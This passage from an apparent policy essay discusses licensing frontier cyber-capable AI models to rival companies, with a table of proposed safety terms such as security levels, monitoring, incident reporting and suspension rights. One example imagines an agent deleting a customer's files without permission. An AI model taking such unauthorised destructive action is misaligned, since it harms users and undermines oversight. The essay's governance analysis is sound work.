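Keeping a model from a rival protects the public only until the rival, or someone less careful, builds a similar one. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical about five months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. The two companies used different tests, so the five-month gap is only a rough guide to Anthropic's lead.

The gap can be much shorter within one company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* complained that OpenAI had restricted its best cyber model to approved security teams, then sold models with "comparable capabilities" to the public two weeks later. The complaint is partly unfair, because the default version of GPT-6.2 refuses many requests that an approved team could make. But PYMNTS's advice that banks assume attackers have similar tools is sensible, since safeguards sometimes fail and other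 labs are catching up.

Even a short delay can be useful. In the earlier example, a small group of defenders with five months would reduce 1,000 flaws to about 110. The delay is wasted if the lab keeps the model to itself, because nobody else can use it to repair their software. Independent discovery is therefore a better reason to give defenders early access than to share the weights with anyone. It also suggests that a lab should not make large sacrifices to keep a capability secret unless it has good evidence that others are years away from developing it.

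### Safety terms for a licence

In its August notice to SpaceX, OpenAI said it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure that an integration "provides for safety at scale". It did not publish any of those terms. The risks described here suggest what such a contract should contain:

| Term | Main risk | With hosted access | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Theft | The rival protects passwords and saved answers | The rival's site meets a stated RAND level before delivery |
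| Equal safeguards | Misuse through the rival's product | The rival identifies users and obeys stop signals | The rival runs the filters and monitoring itself |
| Incident reports | A fault or attack that only one company sees | Both sides report serious cases quickly | The same, plus any suspected theft |
| Outside audit | Breaches that the licensor can't see | Checks on accounts and stored data | Checks on every copy and altered version |
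| Staged access | Attackers getting a capability before defenders are ready | Security staff first, then wider resale | A limited trial at one site |
| Right to suspend | A danger that appears after signing | The licensor closes access | The rival must switch off its copies |

The security standard for weights should depend on what the model can do. SL3 might be enough for a model that writes good advertisements. Foreign intelligence agencies would very much want a model that can break into well-protected systems, so SL4 looks like a reasonable minimum for Astra. Even SL4 would not stop the most determined agencies. If the rival can't meet the standard, it should get only hosted access or no access.

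"Equal safeguards" should mean safeguards equal to those in the licensor's own product. This protects the public from a weaker version and the rival from a needlessly restrictive one. With a weights licence, the rival would also have to pay for monitoring, which OpenAI describes as expensive. A company that pays for each check and loses customers when a check goes wrong will be tempted to run fewer, so the auditor should measure how often the safeguards run.

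OpenAI and SpaceX have to report incidents to each other. If SpaceX sees an agent delete a customer's files without permission, OpenAI needs to know in case the same thing is happening in Codex. And if OpenAI finds a new way to trick Astra, SpaceX can watch for it in Grok Build. The contract should set a reporting deadline in hours and state that a report is not an admission of fault. Otherwise, each company's lawyers will advise it to delay reporting.

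The licensor should be able to suspend access immediately in an emergency, because a model like Astra can do a lot of damage in a day. But a licensor could easily abuse this right by claiming a safety problem in the week of its rival's biggest launch. The contract could require an outside expert to review any suspension within, say, five days after it begins. If the expert found no real danger, the licensor would have to restore access and compensate the rival, which would discourage false alarms.
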